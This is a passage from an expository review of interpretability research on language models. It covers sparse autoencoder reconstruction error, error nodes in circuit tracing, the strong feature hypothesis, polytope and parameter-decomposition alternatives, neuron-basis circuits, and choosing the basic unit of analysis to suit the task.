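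The error of the medical SAEs was also less linearly predictable. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear, and conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. The gain in explained variance supports the claim that the error is smaller. But they also report a higher FVU_nonlinear, which is a share of the activations' variance, not of the error, so the nonlinear part grew relative to that variance while the total error shrank. The same thing happens in the two-feature example when the SAE learns its first latent, even though one feature is still missing. The result is therefore consistent with better training on medical text, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is complete.

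A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that another training run would find the same features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when computation is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while dictionaries from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones. The medical SAEs were trained on only 49 million tokens, so it would be useful to know whether a second run finds the same features.

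### Errors inside circuits

Reconstruction error is a problem for circuit tracing because the later layers of the original model depend on the whole activation vector. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs deal with this by adding an error node for each token and layer, which holds the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. If the real output pushes a later latent up by 10 and the transcoder's latents account for 7, the error node contributes the other 3. The sums then match the original model on that prompt, but the graph doesn't explain where the 3 came from, because error nodes have outgoing arrows and no incoming ones.

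Error nodes can be essential to a circuit. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream eliminated the model's performance on this task. Restoring a narrow group of SAE latents in the later middle layers brought it back.

This suggests that the errors matter for this task mainly because they affect those later latents. An intermediate result may be hard to represent with one layer's dictionary but easy with a later layer's. The researchers propose that the model spreads some features over several layers, so an SAE trained on a single layer captures only part of each, but they got stuck when they tried to test this with a crosscoder.

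SAEs trained on earlier parts of the network contain some information about later errors. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10 percent of the total error from the SAE latents of the components that feed into that layer. So at least some of the error reflects things that SAEs can represent elsewhere in the model, though most of it remained unexplained.

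## Proposals for a basic unit other than the feature

Neurons, SAE latents, circles and curves are all ways of describing activations. The procedure that produces the activations lies in the weights and activation functions, and researchers may describe the activations well yet learn little about that procedure. Some researchers therefore suspect that the field has had trouble finding its basic unit because it has looked for one in the activations.

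### The weak claim and the strong one

In August 2024, Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, published an essay titled *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought the evidence supported the weak version well, but that further examples would add little support for the strong one, because finding a direction for Arabic script, for instance, doesn't show that a network contains only features of that kind.

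Much work on SAEs also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption. It doesn't follow from the strong version, since a network could consist entirely of directions that mean nothing to us. If both are true, a large enough catalog of features and their connections would completely describe the network. This is the strong feature hypothesis. Smith wasn't sure how many researchers would defend it, but he thought their methods often relied on it. For example, judging latents by the texts that activate them makes sense only if a latent's meaning shows in those texts.

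He gave several reasons to doubt that it does. There is no obvious list of simple concepts for the directions to represent. "Dog" may be one concept or a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" may be its own concept or a variation on "dog". A program's internal variables also need not correspond to anything outside it. A variable that counts how often a loop has run has an exact role, but someone who saw only the program's inputs and outputs would struggle to say what it means. A direction can also play a broader role than its strongest activations suggest. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, though many of them looked more specialized in the texts that activated them most.

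The point about internal variables has held up best. Feucht and colleagues later studied neuron 8409 in Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron seems to mix months with times of day when judged by the texts that activate it, but they found that it has a single role when the model adds numbers.

### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's objection to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett rejected the idea that a system can only use knowledge it represents explicitly, as a spreadsheet cell holds a number. He argued that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that the system is disposed to behave in the right way but no part of it explicitly represents the rule.

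A chess player probably has some explicit representation of the board but still has to choose a move on that inner board, which is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If every step required another explicit representation, the explanation would never end, so at some point the system must act without one. A network might move knights correctly because of many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no feature for how knights move.

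Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results for the preferred move, some variable must record the decision, but perhaps nothing records the reasons. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the example shows only that tacit computation is possible.

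If knowledge can be tacit, it is harder to estimate how many features a dictionary has missed. Olah used the facts Claude could recall to guess that it has at least a hundred times as many features as his group had found. Smith thought this kind of inference worked only if a network needs a direction for everything it knows. He suggested that circuits might be the primary objects, and that features might sometimes be a by-product of what the circuits do.

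In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong rather than possibly wrong. He now thought the endless regress refuted any version that includes monosemanticity, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something has to explain how the feature understands it. This seems too strong, since in the 2020 account each feature is computed from simpler ones, so the chain ends at the pixels or tokens. The regress is still an objection to treating a catalog of features as an explanation without the circuits of Claim 2.

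Readers of the essay mostly agreed with it, but some asked whether anyone could test the strong version of the hypothesis. One pointed out that existing techniques could not distinguish a network with no further features from one whose further features humans can't interpret. Smith answered that finding a structure with a clear function that did not fit the hypothesis would be evidence against it, and cited the circular features that Engels and colleagues had found. He also warned that researchers could rescue the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer. Another reader asked whether MLP layers were already a counterexample, since they are not linear. Smith called this the most straightforward interpretation. However, the hypothesis concerns what a layer reads and writes, and it allows non-linear steps in between. The same reader noted that the hypothesis would be a very weak claim if those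 steps did most of the computation.

Smith also argued that the strong version predicts a set of true features that a good enough SAE should converge on, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Korznikov and colleagues have since found some evidence, but only for one kind of SAE and for directions that were all equally common.

### Regions instead of directions

In an earlier proposal, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) started from the non-linear steps. They pointed out that a direction may not keep its meaning when an activation vector becomes longer.

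Lengthening an activation vector without changing its direction can change what later layers represent, which conflicts with the view that direction carries all the meaning and length only the intensity. Suppose a layer's activation has strength *s* along some direction, and the next layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(*s*) and ReLU(*s* − 1). Their outputs are (0.5, 0) when *s* is 0.5 and (1, 0) when *s* is 1, which are vectors in the same direction. When *s* is 3, the outputs are (3, 2), which is a different direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar caused in InceptionV1, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah.

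The outputs turn at *s* = 1 because the second neuron switches on there. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network only takes weighted sums and adds constants, and a series of these steps can be combined into one. The inputs that produce the same pattern of active neurons fill a flat-sided region called a polytope. Within a polytope, the network applies a single linear rule (plus a constant), so directions keep their meaning at any length. Black and colleagues name each polytope by its spline code, a list with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. In the example, the code is 10 for positive strengths below 1 and 11 for strengths above 1.

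Two polytopes that share a boundary differ only in whether one neuron is active, so the network usually applies similar affine transformations in both. The proposed unit is therefore a group of neighboring polytopes with similar transformations, within which directions can still represent features.

The first of three predictions Black and colleagues tested was that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each. They clustered activations from GPT-2 Small using only the spline codes, and most of the clusters made sense. One early-layer cluster contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained terms for patient groups in medical trials. This is weak evidence for polytopes, because any small enough region of activation space tends to contain similar things. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer with a standard method, non-negative matrix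 factorization, and most of these also had one meaning each, even across many polytopes.

The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between things the network must tell apart. Since images of different classes also lie further apart, the researchers divided the number of differing entries in two spline codes by the distance between the activations:

density = (number of neurons that differ) / ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖

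In InceptionV1, the density of polytope boundaries was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in layers closer to the output, and was absent from an untrained network. This is the best evidence for polytopes as a basic unit, because it links their boundaries to what the network has learned.

The third prediction, that a stretched activation changes class where it crosses many boundaries, mostly failed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the origin and the activation, but many class changes occurred far from the origin, where boundaries were few. Black and colleagues concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

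One difficulty is the number of polytopes. Thirty neurons have about a billion possible on-off patterns, though not all of them occur, and real layers have thousands of neurons. Clustering makes the number manageable, but the worse problem is that regions can't be split into meaningful parts. Someone who understands a direction for "red" and another for "square" can work out what their sum means, but understanding a region that contains red squares doesn't help them understand one that contains blue squares. Black and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to break a polytope description into features that people could understand independently, and they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

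### Components of the weights

Two of the polytope authors, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, later helped to develop a method that decomposes the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a network's weights as a sum:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

Each component *P* is meant to be one mechanism, a piece of the computation that the network needs for only some inputs. It can include weights from several layers.

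Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights. For the minimality loss, the method estimates how much each component matters for a given input, runs the network with only the most important ones, and penalizes any change in the output. The simplicity loss penalizes components with high rank, where rank is roughly the number of separate directions a matrix reads from.

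The invented layer for cats and cars shows why all three are necessary. Suppose its weights receive one number for "cat" and one for "car", and turn them into (4, 3) and (3, 4). With a semicolon between rows, the weight matrix is (4, 3; 3, 4). Kept whole, it is a single component, but it has rank 2. Divided into its four separate weights, it consists of very simple components, but every photograph of a cat needs two of them. The remaining option is

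(4, 3; 3, 4) = (4, 0; 3, 0) + (0, 3; 0, 4)

Here the network needs only the first component to process a photograph of a cat and only the second to process a photograph of a car. Each component has rank 1. The components are monosemantic even though both neurons are polysemantic.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. For the network from *Toy Models* with five features in two dimensions, it found a separate component for each feature. It also separated the computations in the network that uses 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to 100 features. It did the same for a version that spreads these computations over two layers, where a separate dictionary for each layer would have found only fragments of them. The 50-neuron result is harder to interpret because the network's apparent computation in superposition depended on a quirk of its training target, as Bhagat and colleagues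 showed.

The earlier method needed a lot of computation because every component was as large as the whole network, and its results were sensitive to the settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed both problems. Its components are rank-1 pieces of individual weight matrices, and small networks are trained to predict how important each piece is for each input. During training, the method scales the unimportant pieces down by random amounts and penalizes changes in the output. A piece therefore counts as unimportant only if the output stays the same whether the piece is kept, removed or scaled down.

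This version handled toy models that were only slightly larger. Christensen and Riggs later adapted it to GPT-2 Small and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball, but a few recognizable components fall far short of explaining the whole model. Scale is the main weakness of parameter decomposition. It may also have the same problem of non-unique dictionaries, because researchers still have to choose how much weight to give each loss, and low rank is an assumption about mechanisms, just as sparsity is an assumption about features.

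### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to the neuron, which the field had abandoned as its basic unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025) reported that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE latents.

Earlier comparisons had favored latents over neurons by a wide margin, but the "neurons" in those studies were coordinates of an MLP layer's output to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just after the activation function, and a better way of estimating how much each neuron contributes to the output. About a hundred neurons were then enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting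 from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

Neurons have the practical advantage of being part of the original model. A circuit made of neurons requires no dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error or error nodes.

These results are compatible with superposition. If a neuron has five unrelated meanings and each is rare, a given prompt will usually involve only one of them, so the other four don't complicate that prompt's circuit, though they still complicate a catalog of what neurons mean. A small circuit may also still be hard to interpret, because someone has to work out what each of the hundred neurons contributes, and most neurons in GPT-2 XL had no good short description. The results therefore weaken the argument that researchers need learned dictionaries to find small circuits, but they don't show that each neuron has one fixed meaning.

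### Choosing a unit for a purpose

By 2026, "feature" could refer to at least four things. Joshi and colleagues list neurons, directions, dictionary entries and circuit nodes, and they attribute the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. They deliberately use a minimal definition, in which any subspace is a feature and experiments determine whether it means anything.

One proposal is to choose the unit according to the task instead of looking for one that suits every task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that tasks differ in how precisely researchers have to identify the parts of a representation. A linear classifier requires the least precision, since it works equally well after any invertible linear transformation of the coordinates. Steering requires the right subspace for a concept, but not particular axes within it. Moving a model from Monday to Thursday, for example,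 requires only the plane that contains the circle of weekdays. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinate. A flaw such as feature absorption could therefore ruin one task without harming another.

Smith similarly concluded that directions might be good enough for finding examples of worrying behavior, but not for ruling it out. In December 2025, he, Engels and others joined Neel Nanda in arguing that interpretability researchers should measure their progress by how well their methods do on well-chosen practical tasks, not by internal scores such as reconstruction error.

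Joshi and colleagues object that this doesn't avoid the question of what is inside the network. Success on a practice task predicts success on the real one only if it rules out internal explanations that would lead to success on the practice task but failure on the real one. They cite cases where classifiers built on SAE latents failed when the kind of data changed. A unit that serves one purpose well can also mislead researchers about another. Joshi and colleagues cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that how accurately a probe could read a property from the language model BERT's activations did not correlate with how much BERT's word predictions depended on that property. A probe's direction can therefore be useful for labeling text but tell us little about how the model predicts words.

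Barez and colleagues treat the practical approach and the search for complete understanding as two of six research orientations, each with its own goals and trade-offs. They class linear representation as a core hypothesis of the field and list the relation between interpretation and truth among its open problems. Researchers can therefore use directions as an approximation without believing that a network consists of them. Engineers use many approximations this way, but they usually know when one will fail. Black and colleagues had hoped that polytope boundaries would show when directions fail, but the boundaries showed only the smallest range over which the approximation holds.
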